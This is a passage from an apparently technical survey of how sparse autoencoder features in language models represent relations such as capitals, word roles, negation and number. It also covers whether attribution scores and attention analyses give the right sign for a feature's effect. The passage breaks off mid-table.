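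These clusters may represent the kind of answer rather than the relation itself. All capitals are cities and all Spanish translations are Spanish words, so features that promote cities or Spanish words would pass all these tests. Synonyms share no such property, since a synonym of "like" and a synonym of "break" can be as different as any two verbs. Deng and colleagues explain the failures similarly and suggest that attention heads represent these relations better. The past tense fits this explanation less well, because past-tense verbs do share a grammatical form.

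The prompts in the study all start from the country. Reversing them would help to distinguish features for the relation from features for answers that are cities. "Abuja is the capital of" expresses the same relation as "The capital of Nigeria is", but its answer is a country. At the final token, features for the relation should be active on both prompts, while features for city answers should be active only on the second.

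The dictionary may have features for synonyms or antonyms despite the zeros in the table. The method excludes features that are common in ordinary text and those that never rank in the top five at any token, and the researchers chose the clusters for each relation by hand. Searching the automatic feature descriptions would have worked even worse, because none of the clusters from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some translation clusters had descriptions about programming.

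### Synonyms, antonyms and categories

Feature codes contain information about synonyms and antonyms, but it may be spread over hundreds of features. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) put pairs of words from WordNet, a lexical database, into sentences such as "The word A relates to B". Each pair was unrelated or had one of four relations: synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy (from "dog" to the more general "animal") or hyponymy (from "dog" to the more specific "beagle"). A linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified 98% of antonyms at its best layer, 84% of hyponyms, 75% of hypernyms and 74% of synonyms.

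They then trained a probe on SAE features and selected the 256 features with the largest weights for each relation. They added these features to unrelated pairs and separately removed them from pairs that had the relation.

| Relation | Unrelated pairs that switched to the relation (net) | Related pairs that lost the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 79% | 62% |
| Hyponymy | 75% | 41% |
| Hypernymy | 69% | 35% |
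| Synonymy | 66% | 24% |

Random sets of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. In GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, even the selected features had weak or unstable effects.

Diera and Scherp stress that all these effects are on the probe's answer, not on the model's output. They also chose the features for their large weights in the probe, so changing those features was bound to change its answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the feature code contains information about the relations, but little evidence that Llama uses these particular features or that any one of them is dedicated to a relation.

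For both hierarchical relations, adding features strengthened the probe's preference by about 3 standard deviations, but removing them weakened it by 0.94 for hyponymy and only 0.18 for hypernymy. Diera and Scherp infer that the model encodes hypernymy redundantly across many features and hyponymy in a compact set. This is plausible, but they used 256 features for each relation, so they did not directly measure how compact either encoding is. The shares of pairs that lost the correct label were also close, at 35% and 41%.

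A test with reversed word order is more relevant to role assignment. Swapping the two words in a sentence turns hypernymy into hyponymy and vice versa, so the correct label changes but the words do not. On Llama, the probe's accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for hypernymy and from 89% to 65% for hyponymy. If the activations did not depend on word order, the probe would have given the same answers as before, and its accuracy on the reversed sentences could not have exceeded about 12%. The model's activations must therefore distinguish the two orders. However, the probe read the activations directly, so its success does not show that the feature code preserves this distinction.

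### Givers and recipients

Most evidence on role assignment comes from the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 has to complete "John gave a drink to" with the other name in the prompt, "Mary". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used it to compare SAEs with dictionaries that they built from the known roles. They approximated activations in the relevant attention heads as

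$$x \approx \bar{x} + u_{\text{recipient}} + u_{\text{giver}} + u_{\text{order}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over all prompts. The vector for "Mary is the recipient" is the average activation on prompts where she is the recipient, minus $\bar{x}$. They calculated the vectors for givers in the same way, and the last vector records which of the two names comes first.

This supervised dictionary has a separate vector for each name in each role. GPT-2 could still perform the task when the researchers replaced its activations with sums of the dictionary's vectors. Swapping one vector for another changed the corresponding role or order and left the others mostly intact. GPT-2's activations therefore contain the roles in a form that a dictionary could represent.

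Some SAEs learned a useful version of this structure without labels. Makelov and colleagues used each SAE to edit an activation by removing one feature and adding another. They then checked whether the model made the same prediction as it did with the activation from a prompt where the role or order was different. TopK SAEs trained on activations from the task's own prompts did nearly as well as the supervised dictionary. Standard SAEs trained on ordinary web text did much worse, and their reconstructions lost much of the information needed for the task. Public dictionaries are also trained on broad text, so their results may be closer to those of the web-text SAEs.

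Even specialised SAEs can miss a role. One attention head in layer 10 uses information about both the recipient and the giver, and removing either changes the difference between the two names' logits by about 0.5. In the best setting, the SAEs had a reasonably accurate feature (an F1 score of at least 0.5) for 85% of names as recipients, but for only 10% of names as givers. The recipient vectors were slightly longer than the giver vectors. When the researchers shrank the recipient vectors and retrained the SAEs, more giver features appeared. They call it occlusion when an SAE learns the stronger attribute and largely misses the weaker one, although the model uses both.

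Occlusion makes it harder to tell whether a feature for the recipient is really a feature for the next word, which is the task's main ambiguity. By layer 10, attention heads in the previous layer have already started copying the answer to the final token. Features for givers would be better evidence of role assignment, because the giver is never the correct answer, but the SAEs mostly failed to learn them.

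The SAEs learned ten or more features for the order of the names instead of one for each order. Each feature was active on a small group of prompts with the same order but no other obvious similarity. Retraining from different random starting points produced features that were more alike than chance would predict, so random variation in training does not fully explain the split. In a simplified example with two clusters of activations, SAEs with many features could achieve a lower training loss than an ideal SAE with one feature per cluster. A researcher looking for a single feature for word order could therefore miss the distinction even though the code contains it.

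### How much do role-selective features matter?

*From Correlation to Cause* then tested how much GPT-2 relies on features like these. Each of the 16 names had a feature whose activation averaged 30 to 52 when the name was the recipient and at most 7 when it was the giver. On prompts where a feature's name was the recipient, removing that feature lowered the difference between the correct and incorrect names' logits by an average of 0.67, out of about 3.7. Removing it had almost no effect on other prompts.

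Removing the 15 most selective features together left the model correct on 98% of prompts, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways. But each prompt has only one recipient, so most of those 15 features had little relevance to any given prompt. The top ten features belong to ten of the 16 names. If their effects are independent, removing all ten should lower the average logit difference by about $0.67\times 10/16$, or 0.42, and the actual reduction was 0.39. The experiment shows that the main feature for a name accounts for a modest part of the model's preference, but it does not test removing all the features for that name.

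The most selective features were not the most influential. The feature for Sid was about 320 times as active for the recipient as for the giver, yet removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.34. The feature for Jane was 19 times as active for the recipient, and removing it lowered the logit difference by 1.16. Across ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. The sample is small, but it shows that a large difference in activation does not guarantee a large effect on the output.

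The features' effects also depended on wording. When the second half of the prompt became "it was John who handed a drink to", the features stayed strongly active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A monitor based on the features still worked perfectly on the new wording. However, the task was only to separate prompts with a given name as recipient from prompts without that name, so it did not test role assignment.

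The same feature responded most strongly to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate as recipients, all names outside the SAE's training data. This result is closer to the problem of shared features, because if Anna and Mark swapped roles, the feature could be prominent on both prompts, and its activation would not show who should receive the drink.

### Above, below, left and right

A spatial relation depends on its type and on which object fills each role. "The cat is above the dog" and "the dog is above the cat" contain the same type of relation, but the animals swap roles, so the sentences describe different scenes. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) looked for spatial features in LLaVA-More, a model that adds an image encoder to Llama 3.1 8B. They took SAEs trained on the text-only Llama and continued training them on activations from the combined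 model. They then selected features whose decoder directions had changed substantially and that responded to visual input and were active more often on spatial questions than on general ones.

To exclude features that only responded to words such as "left" in the question, they replaced the question with a neutral prompt, such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image," and kept the features that stayed active. This controls for individual relation words, but a feature for spatial language in general could also stay active because the new prompt still asks about positions.

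Removing individual features reduced accuracy on a set of spatial questions by 15.5 percentage points for "above", 11.2 for "below", 10.2 for "at the right side of" and 9.1 for "left of". Accuracy on general questions about images fell by less than 1 point, and removing random features from the same layers had little effect. These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical spatial feature, because they are for the features with the largest effects and Naghashyar and colleagues tested each one on examples that activated it strongly.

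The results are evidence that the dictionaries contain features for relation type. A feature for "above" could help the model decide whether a caption is true without representing which object is on top, if other features or attention supply the objects' positions. To test whether features represent each object's role, a researcher could keep the image fixed and swap the two objects in the caption, which would change whether the caption is true but leave the relation word the same.

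### Negation and grammatical number

Negation is the best-supported case of a single feature controlling a relation-like property. Nguyen and colleagues gave three models sentences to translate into English or Vietnamese. In each model, they added or subtracted the decoder direction of one SAE feature while the model processed the original sentence. They counted a translation as successful if it reversed the original sentence's polarity but otherwise kept its content.

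In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 9B, the interventions succeeded in at least 91% of cases in English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. The feature in Llama 3.1 8B was weaker, especially on Vietnamese, where it added negation in 72% of cases and removed it in 57%. The researchers selected the features using English sentences, but all three also worked on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, with success rates between 77% and 99%.

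Gemma's feature was active on negation markers such as "not", Llama's on words in negated contexts, and Qwen's on both. A feature that detects markers can therefore have a strong and general effect on meaning, since later layers can use it to determine that the sentence is negative. But it may not show what the negation applies to. "The dogs that did not bark chased the cats" and "The dogs that barked did not chase the cats" both contain "not", and summing features over tokens might give nearly the same list for each. Nguyen and colleagues studied only single-clause sentences and sentences with negation in the main clause, so their results do not show whether the features distinguish such pairs.

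Grammatical number is an opposition in which one side, the plural, has much more effective features than the other. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and found features for plural nouns, for plural subjects of main clauses and for producing a plural verb. Removing these features from a plural subject made the model choose a singular verb, and adding them to a singular subject made it choose a plural one. Features for singular nouns and verbs were less effective. Results were similar for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

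They conclude that Pythia uses a privative encoding, which marks plurals and treats singular as the default. This encoding suits an SAE because feature activations cannot be negative. One feature cannot represent plural with a positive value and singular with a negative one, so the dictionary must either have a feature for each or represent one by the other's absence.

If number is encoded privatively, with no feature for singular, the basic attribution score on a singular prompt assigns no credit to number, because inactive features always score zero. Comparing the prompt with its plural counterpart solves this problem because the plural feature's activation differs between the two. Its contrastive score can then show that the feature's absence contributed to the singular verb.

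The feature for a plural main subject is also related to role assignment. In "the man near the cars", a feature for plural nouns should be active at "cars", but a feature for a plural main subject should not be. The second feature therefore depends on the noun's grammatical role, which does not always match who is acting, since the subject of a passive sentence is not the one acting. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that some Pythia features active on plural nouns do not affect the verb, so being active on the right noun is not enough to show that a feature matters for agreement.

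### Why sparsity can favour cue words

Some features that seem to represent a relation may instead respond to cue words, the words that usually accompany it. Selecting features by contrast makes the two easier to confuse. If spatial questions contain "left" and "above" more often than general questions do, features for those words will stand out in the comparison, whether or not they represent how objects are arranged.

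The sparsity penalty can make the problem worse. Suppose a standard SAE has the penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ with $\lambda = 0.2$, and a cue word and a relation each add a component of length 1 to the activation. The cue's component always points in the same direction, so one feature can represent it. The relation's component is spread over 100 perpendicular directions, with magnitude 0.1 along each and signs that vary between examples, so no single direction fits it.

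If a feature represents the cue at strength $z$, the cue contributes $(1-z)^2+0.2z$ to the loss. This reaches its minimum of 0.19 at $z=0.9$, compared with 1 if the feature stays off. For each part of the relation, the loss is lowest with the feature off, as in the earlier example of a component of length 0.1. The SAE therefore reconstructs most of the cue and leaves the whole relation in the reconstruction error, although the cue and the relation have the same length.

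A fixed limit on the number of active features, as in a TopK SAE, also favors the cue over the relation, because capturing the cue takes one feature and capturing the relation would take 100. Real relations need not be this spread out, and the results on negation and number show that some are not.

Two controls can identify a cue feature. Researchers can insert the suspected cue into text that does not express the relation, and they can express the relation without the cue, as Naghashyar and colleagues tried to do with their neutral prompts. A feature that is active in the first case but not in the second probably represents the word.

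Cue features are particularly unhelpful for role swaps because the two sentences contain exactly the same words. A dictionary weighted towards cue features would therefore tend to produce the same feature set for both sentences, which causes problems for attribution. In other contrasts, such as negation, one prompt has an added word that a cue feature can detect.

### Related concepts with different features

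Relations can also exist between concepts that share almost no features. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compares words for states of water with temperatures in Celsius. For example, "icy water" corresponds to about 1°C and "boiling water" to 100°C. The vector for each concept is Gemma 2 2B's average activation on texts with the concept minus its average on texts without it. None of the texts about water mentioned a numerical temperature.

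They then subtracted one vector from another in the same domain, such as icy water from boiling water, and called the difference a move. Within each domain, they measured how similar every move was to every other. Finally, they checked whether pairs of moves that were similar for water were also similar for the corresponding temperatures.

At layer 10, the rank correlation between the two patterns was 0.62. Randomly reassigning the water words to temperatures gave an average correlation of 0.31, with 95% of values below about 0.41. Corresponding moves were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07, so the match did not depend on one common direction for "warmer". The same pattern appeared in two 32-billion-parameter models. Cowley and colleagues measured how the concepts are arranged but did not show that the models use this arrangement to compare them.

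The SAE features showed almost no sign of this correspondence. For each concept, Cowley and colleagues took the 20 features whose average activation rose most when the concept was present. The mean Jaccard overlap between these sets was 0.016 for matching words and temperatures and 0.012 for mismatched ones. "Boiling water" and 100°C shared none of their top 20 features.

The average overlap between matched pairs was 0.016 across the 18 words. Two lists of 20 features that share a single feature have an overlap of 1/39, or about 0.026, so the average pair shared less than one feature. Most of the overlap came from two general features. Five words for frozen water each shared a feature for winter weather and clothing with the matching temperature, and six of the seven phrases such as "hot water" shared a feature for temperature measurements with theirs. These 11 cases are enough to explain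 the average.

Cowley and colleagues conclude that SAEs would not have detected the relation between the two domains. This is true if we only compare feature lists, because a feature code describes one activation at a time and the relation is a pattern in the differences between many activations. But the dictionary may still preserve the relation. If the SAE's reconstructions are accurate enough to preserve those differences, the same analysis of moves should work on them too.

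Low feature overlap is therefore weak evidence that a model treats two concepts as unrelated, and high overlap is weak evidence that it treats two prompts alike. In both cases, the relevant information may be in how the activations differ rather than which features they share.

### Which relations have dedicated features?

The evidence for dedicated features is strong for negation and plural number, where interventions changed the output of several models in the expected way. It is also good for relations such as "capital of" and "translate into Spanish", though these features may represent the type of answer rather than the relation itself. Ablation tests in one model support the existence of features for spatial relations. A probe can recover information about synonymy, antonymy and the two hierarchical relations from the feature code, but there is little evidence of dedicated features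 for them that affect the model's output.

SAEs trained on the indirect-object task learned features for names as recipients, but these may only represent the model's prediction of the next word, since the recipient's name is the next word in that task. Features for givers would avoid this ambiguity, but they were mostly missing. None of these experiments shows that a general-purpose dictionary has features that track which animal is chasing which when the same two animals swap roles.

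## Does attribution give the right sign for a shared feature's effect?

Suppose a feature for chasing is equally active on "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". The feature can still help explain the different answers if it raises the logit of "dogs" relative to "cats" on the first prompt and lowers it on the second. Its basic score would then change sign between the prompts, as in the earlier example with $m = zs$.

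This works in practice only if the effects of real features vary with context, the score gets the sign right on each prompt, and the sign stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the template. None of the studies below used role-swapped prompts, but each is relevant to at least one of these conditions.

The metric has to stay the same for both prompts. Otherwise, a change in the sign of a feature's effect can be missed. For example, a feature might help the model copy whichever animal is the right answer. Its effect on the logit of "dogs" minus the logit of "cats" is then positive when the answer is "dogs" and negative when it is "cats". If the metric were instead the correct answer's logit minus the incorrect answer's, the effect would be positive on both prompts.

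### Removing one feature in many contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to measure how much a feature's effect varies. The method has five steps:

1. On a prompt where the feature is active, replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers and record the logits of every token in the vocabulary.
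2. Repeat the run with the feature's activation set to zero.
3. Subtract the first set of logits from the second. Both runs use a reconstruction, so the difference is due to the feature and not to the reconstruction error.
4. Do this for up to 64 contexts and scale each vector of logit changes to length 1, which leaves only its direction.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors and examine the shape of the resulting cloud.

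Removing the feature always moves the activation at the SAE's layer along the feature's decoder direction. Any variation in the direction of the logit changes must therefore come from later layers.

If the average similarity is close to 1, the feature has one consistent effect, which Hoang and colleagues call a directed ray. In other cases, only the sign of the effect changes. If the effect is $u$ in four contexts and $-u$ in four others, the average similarity is $-1/7$, but all the effects lie on one line. This pattern is called an axis, and FEGA has a separate test for it. Other tests check for several clusters of directions or for a subspace with few dimensions.

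Hoang and colleagues applied FEGA to three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared value-like features, which are tied to fixed information such as the fact that Paris is in France, with pointer-like features. A pointer-like feature supports an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase.

The value-like features came from a benchmark for changing a city's country inside the model without changing other facts about the city. The pointer-like features came from four tasks: continuing a repeated sequence of random words, applying made-up labels, completing rules about invented categories, and translating words. A feature qualified if it was active on at least 90% of a task's prompts, and on at least 90% of the queries in at least 90% of the task's prompt families. The translation task is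 a mixed case because it also depends on vocabulary the model already knows.

| Shape of the effects | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction (ray) | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| One line, both signs (axis) | 0 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| A few directions | 3 | 1,078 | 435 | 531 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| No pattern assigned | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
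| Total | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

(The third row combines several of FEGA's categories, and the value-like totals leave out features with fewer than eight usable contexts.)

Consistent effects were very rare for both kinds. Value-like features had structured effects much more often, in 14 to 37% of cases depending on the SAE, but these effects usually involved several directions. These results come from one layer of one model, and many features had no assigned pattern, which limits what the percentages can show.

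The model depends on the pointer-like features even though their effects have no fixed direction. In the labelling task, removing nine features from the TopK SAE lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine random features with similar activity lowered it only to 94%. Those nine features were active on nearly every prompt, whatever the correct label was. This resembles the case of the two animals, in that the prompts share features the model needs, but their presence does not indicate the answer.

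Only 14 of the 10,632 value-like features, and none of the pointer-like ones, formed an axis, but signs could still change often, because FEGA compares effects on the whole vocabulary, whereas an attribution score measures the effect on a single number. If a feature's effects in two contexts are nearly perpendicular, its effect on "dogs" minus "cats" could easily be positive in one and negative in the other. A feature could also favour "dogs" over "cats" in every context while its effects on other words vary. Measuring each effect along the chosen metric would distinguish these cases.

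Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, gives an example of a feature whose effect depends on context. Two features of a cross-layer transcoder are active on the same token when a prompt asks for the colour of grass. Both respond to text about green and directly promote words for green. Inhibiting the first changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the second changes nothing. The second feature mostly connects to later features for colour codes in programming. When the prompt asks for the hex value of green, inhibiting this second feature changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

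A shared label is a poor guide to a feature's effect. Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. Only one feature per group affected the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, that feature's average rank was 0.457 when Claude had only the texts that activate each feature most. The average improved to 0.446 when Claude also had the words each feature directly promotes, to 0.381 when it had the texts and the later features each one connects to, and to 0.355 when it had all three. Ten groups is a small sample, but the results suggest that much of a feature's effect depends on what later layers do with it.

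### Why activation differences do not determine effects

Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, activations and outputs alone cannot establish even the sign of an intervention's effect. A feature may therefore be more active on prompts where the model answers "dogs" without promoting that answer.

For example, suppose the activation has two coordinates, and the second is zero on every prompt in the dataset. The functions $F = x_1$, $F = x_1 + 5x_2$ and $F = x_1 - 5x_2$ then give identical outputs on all the data, so no statistic calculated from the data can distinguish them. But adding 1 to the second coordinate changes their outputs by 0, 5 and −5 respectively.

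Real datasets don't cover most directions in activation space. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, which gave at most 11 prompts per group. The differences between 11 activations span at most ten dimensions, and more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside them. A single contrast pair covers only one direction. A researcher with access to the model can instead compute the gradient, which measures how the output responds in every direction.

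Guo and colleagues then derive an exact formula for the gap between what a linear probe predicts and what an intervention does to first order. Let $\rho$ be the average change that the probe predicts, and let $\alpha$ be the average of the edit times the gradient. Then

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e.$$

- The Stein residual $s$ compares the slope that the probe fits across prompts with the model's average local slope. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activation, and can be large if the output curves.
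- The omitted-variable term $c$ covers whatever varies along with the feature in the data but stays put during the intervention. It also covers edits at tokens that the probe does not read.
- The edit–gradient covariance $e$ is non-zero when the model is systematically more sensitive, or less sensitive, on the prompts that receive larger edits. It is zero for steering by a fixed amount.

The omitted-variable term matters for role assignment. In active sentences the first animal is always the one chasing, so a feature for "cats come first" and another for "cats are chasing" would be correlated. If the model's answer depended only on the "cats are chasing" feature, a probe on the "cats come first" feature would still predict a large effect, even though changing that feature alone would not change the answer.

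The covariance between a feature's activation and its gradient can reverse the sign of its average attribution. Suppose a feature has activation 3 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the gradients along its direction are +1 and −2. Its scores are +3 and −2, so on average it adds 0.5 to the output. Multiplying the average activation by the average gradient gives the wrong sign, $2 \times (-0.5) = -1$. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, including the covariance reversed the sign for 26% of the selected features on GPT-2, 17% and 18% on the two Gemma models, and 4% on Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers should therefore multiply activation by gradient on each prompt before averaging.

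### How often is the sign right on a single prompt?

In the single-feature ablations described earlier, the gradient gave the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases and the probe in 17 to 35%. The probe's figures are low partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as a wrong sign. The probe uses only the final token, so it predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive there.

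Their steering experiments are a fairer comparison, because they changed the activation at the final token itself. When the change was as large as the feature's maximum activation, the gradient had the right sign for 95 to 98% of the features chosen by their main discovery method, and the probe for 65 to 83%. The gradient's advantage is smaller here but still clear. For features chosen because their probe coefficients were large, the gradient had the right sign for 93 to 98% and the probe for 50 to 76%. When the change was much smaller, the gradient had the right sign for all 380 features in this group.

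The sign of a feature's effect is easier to predict than its size. The correlation between predicted and actual ablation effects was above 0.94 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, but only about 0.6 on the two Gemma models.

Comparing a feature's effect on two prompts requires the correct sign on both. If errors on the two prompts were independent, an accuracy of 91 to 97% per prompt would make both signs correct in 83 to 94% of cases. For a feature whose true effect has the same sign on both prompts, attribution would then show a false reversal in 6 to 16% of cases. An analysis of hundreds of shared features could therefore produce dozens of false reversals, so important reversals are worth checking by ablation.

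These accuracies may not carry over to role swaps. Guo and colleagues measured the log-probability of the correct answer, not the difference between two competing answers, and they compared prompts that had the same answer.

### When the scores explain a different function

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) report much worse results in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They studied the sentiment of film reviews in GPT-2 Small, using an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7. SHAP divides an output among its inputs by averaging the change each input makes when it is added, over every possible order of adding the inputs. They compared SHAP with integrated gradients, a gradient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average activation, and a probe's weights.

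They calculated importance faithfulness, which is the rank correlation between the size of a feature's score and the size of its measured effect, and directional faithfulness, which is the same correlation with signs included. To measure the effects, they increased each of 116 features at the final token and recorded the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
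|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient times distance from average | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the correlations of 0.26 and above were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For the neural-network probe, the three attribution methods agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. (The methods are mathematically identical for the linear probe.) Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods cannot replace testing them by intervention.

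Guo and colleagues also used GPT-2 Small and an SAE near the same layer, so the choice of model cannot explain why their results differ. A more likely reason is that the scores explain the output of a sentiment probe trained on the SAE's features, while the interventions measure GPT-2's preference between two words. GPT-2 need not use the same features as the probe, so three methods can agree closely about the probe and all predict GPT-2's behaviour poorly. Guo and colleagues instead took the gradient of the same output that they measured.

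Averaging is probably another reason. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is

$$w_j \times (\text{mean activation on 2,000 reviews} - \text{mean activation on 100 background reviews}),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight. Both samples come at random from the same set of reviews, so the difference between the two means should be close to zero and its sign is largely a matter of chance. If a feature's mean activation is 0.50 in the first sample and 0.52 in the second, the average score has the opposite sign to the weight, and a different background sample could reverse it. A directional correlation near zero is what one would expect from such scores. The probe weight does not depend on this difference, which may be why it did much better on direction.

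Scores for individual reviews avoid the cancellation, but their directional correlations were still weak. Among active features they were 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. The task is also less clear-cut than completing "The capital of France is", since a review does not have to continue with either "wonderful" or "awful". The difference between the two logits moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases when Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, and in 70% when they added a clause with a sentiment word.

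Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested whether attribution could pick out the features whose activation these edits had changed, using a measure on which chance is 0.5 and perfect performance is 1. SHAP scored 0.79 when they added a sentiment word but 0.52 when they deleted one. They suggest that a deletion makes many changes, each too small to detect. Another possible reason is that the relevant features are no longer active in the shortened sentence, in which case scoring the original sentence might identify them more easily.

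### Features that a probe uses and features that a model uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between a probe and a model's behaviour. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to give deceptive answers about whether factual statements were true. They then ranked SAE features by how closely each feature's decoder direction aligned with a truth probe, and separately by the average absolute gradient of the model's logit for "True" minus its logit for "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

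Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer on about 12% of statements. Removing the 16 most aligned with the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed about 1%. Removing the 16 with the largest gradients changed only 5%, but this is weak evidence against gradient attribution because the ranking ignores activation and can therefore include inactive features, which contribute nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features by both activation and alignment with the probe, removing 16 changed 18% of answers.

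Signs matter for groups of features too. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the features common to both rankings, the share of changed answers rose to 31% with 96 features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed. The last 30 features had the opposite effect on the answer, so removing them undid much of the earlier change. Both rankings used absolute values, which hide such cancellation.

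In one test on 800 statements, removing 16 of the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times, but the rates also differed: 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of the "False" answers. The features therefore mostly favoured "True", which suggests that a group of features can have a fairly consistent effect on one metric across many prompts.

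### Does the sign survive a change of wording?

An accurate sign on one prompt is of little use if the sign changes with the prompt's format. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using multiple-choice questions from eight datasets and the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3. They wrote each question in three templates and with several orders of the answers. Their metric was the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit among the wrong letters.

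To choose features, they first looked for those that predicted errors and removed any whose activation depended heavily on the format. They then used direct logit attribution, which multiplies a feature's activation by the dot product of its decoder direction with the difference between the output vectors of the two letters. This measures how much the feature directly favors one letter over the other, excluding any effect it has through later layers.

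Editing features in the text of the question or the options changed the metric by an average of 0.19 in absolute terms, compared with 0.15 for random active features. But increases and decreases almost cancelled out, so the average signed change was +0.002 for edits in the question and −0.005 for edits in the options. The direction of a feature's effect was not stable across templates, answer orders or types of intervention. Stronger steering did not reliably have a larger effect either. The change in the metric grew steadily with steering strength in 51.8% of cases, little more than the 46.6% for random features.

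Some of this instability may come from the metric. A feature that always promotes the letter A helps the model when A is correct and hurts it when reordering the answers makes A wrong, so its effect on the metric changes sign even though its effect on A stays the same. This does not explain instability across templates, because changing the template does not change the correct letter. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not use gradients, so their results do not show whether a gradient would have predicted each change of sign correctly.

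A sign reversal between "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" is therefore weak evidence about role assignment unless the sign stays the same when only the wording changes, which the passive versions can test. With the metric held at "dogs" minus "cats", a feature that the model uses according to the roles should have one sign on "cats chase dogs" and "dogs are chased by cats", and the opposite sign on "dogs chase cats" and "cats are chased by dogs". If signs were random, one feature in eight would show this pattern for a given pair of animals, so testing a single pair would produce many false positives. Only about one in 4,000 would show it for all of four separate pairs.

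## Is the relation carried by attention rather than by the features?

If a feature is equally active on two role-swapped prompts but has opposite effects, something else must differ between the prompts, often at another token. In a language model, one token can affect another only through attention. Attention also depends on two tokens at a time, so it can respond to how features are combined across a prompt, information that a list of single features leaves out.

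### What attribution graphs hold fixed

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each token. The dot product of one token's query with an earlier token's key gives an attention score. A softmax turns the scores of all the available tokens into positive weights that add up to 1, known as the attention pattern. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream. The query–key (QK) circuit sets the attention pattern, and the output–value (OV) circuit copies information.

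The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed, so they cover only the OV circuit. They show what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended to one token rather than another. The researchers found that this made the graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the features on the earlier "Sally" to the answer, so we learn that the model copied the name but not how it found the right word to copy. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to features on the tokens of option B but omits the step in which the model picks out 1945 as correct. Freezing attention patterns is still common, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language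 Models* (2026) does the same for Gemma 3 4B.

### The attention score as a sum over pairs

The score itself has a simple form. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the activations at the query and key tokens, and $W_{QK}$ is the product of the head's query and key matrices, the score is $x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k$, usually divided by a constant. Replacing each activation with its features, constant and reconstruction error gives

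$$S_{q,k} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} z_i^{q}\,z_j^{k}\,\big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\big) \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon.$$

Each term in the double sum belongs to a pair of features, one on each token. The term is positive if the pair raises the attention score and negative if the pair lowers it. The expression in brackets depends only on the trained weights, as in an attribution graph.

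Suppose the two sentences about cats and dogs are each followed by "The animals running away are the", and the final token has a feature for "looking for the one being chased" on both prompts. Each animal's token has one feature for the animal and another for its place in the sentence, either "opening noun" or "noun after the verb". All of these features have activation 1 when present. In one head, the final token's feature has a weight of +2 with "noun after the verb", −1 with "opening noun" and 0 with the animal features. The head copies the animal it attends to, which adds 2 to the metric for dogs and subtracts 2 for cats. If we ignore all other tokens, the results are as follows.

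| | Score of "cats" token | Score of "dogs" token | Attention to "dogs" | Metric |
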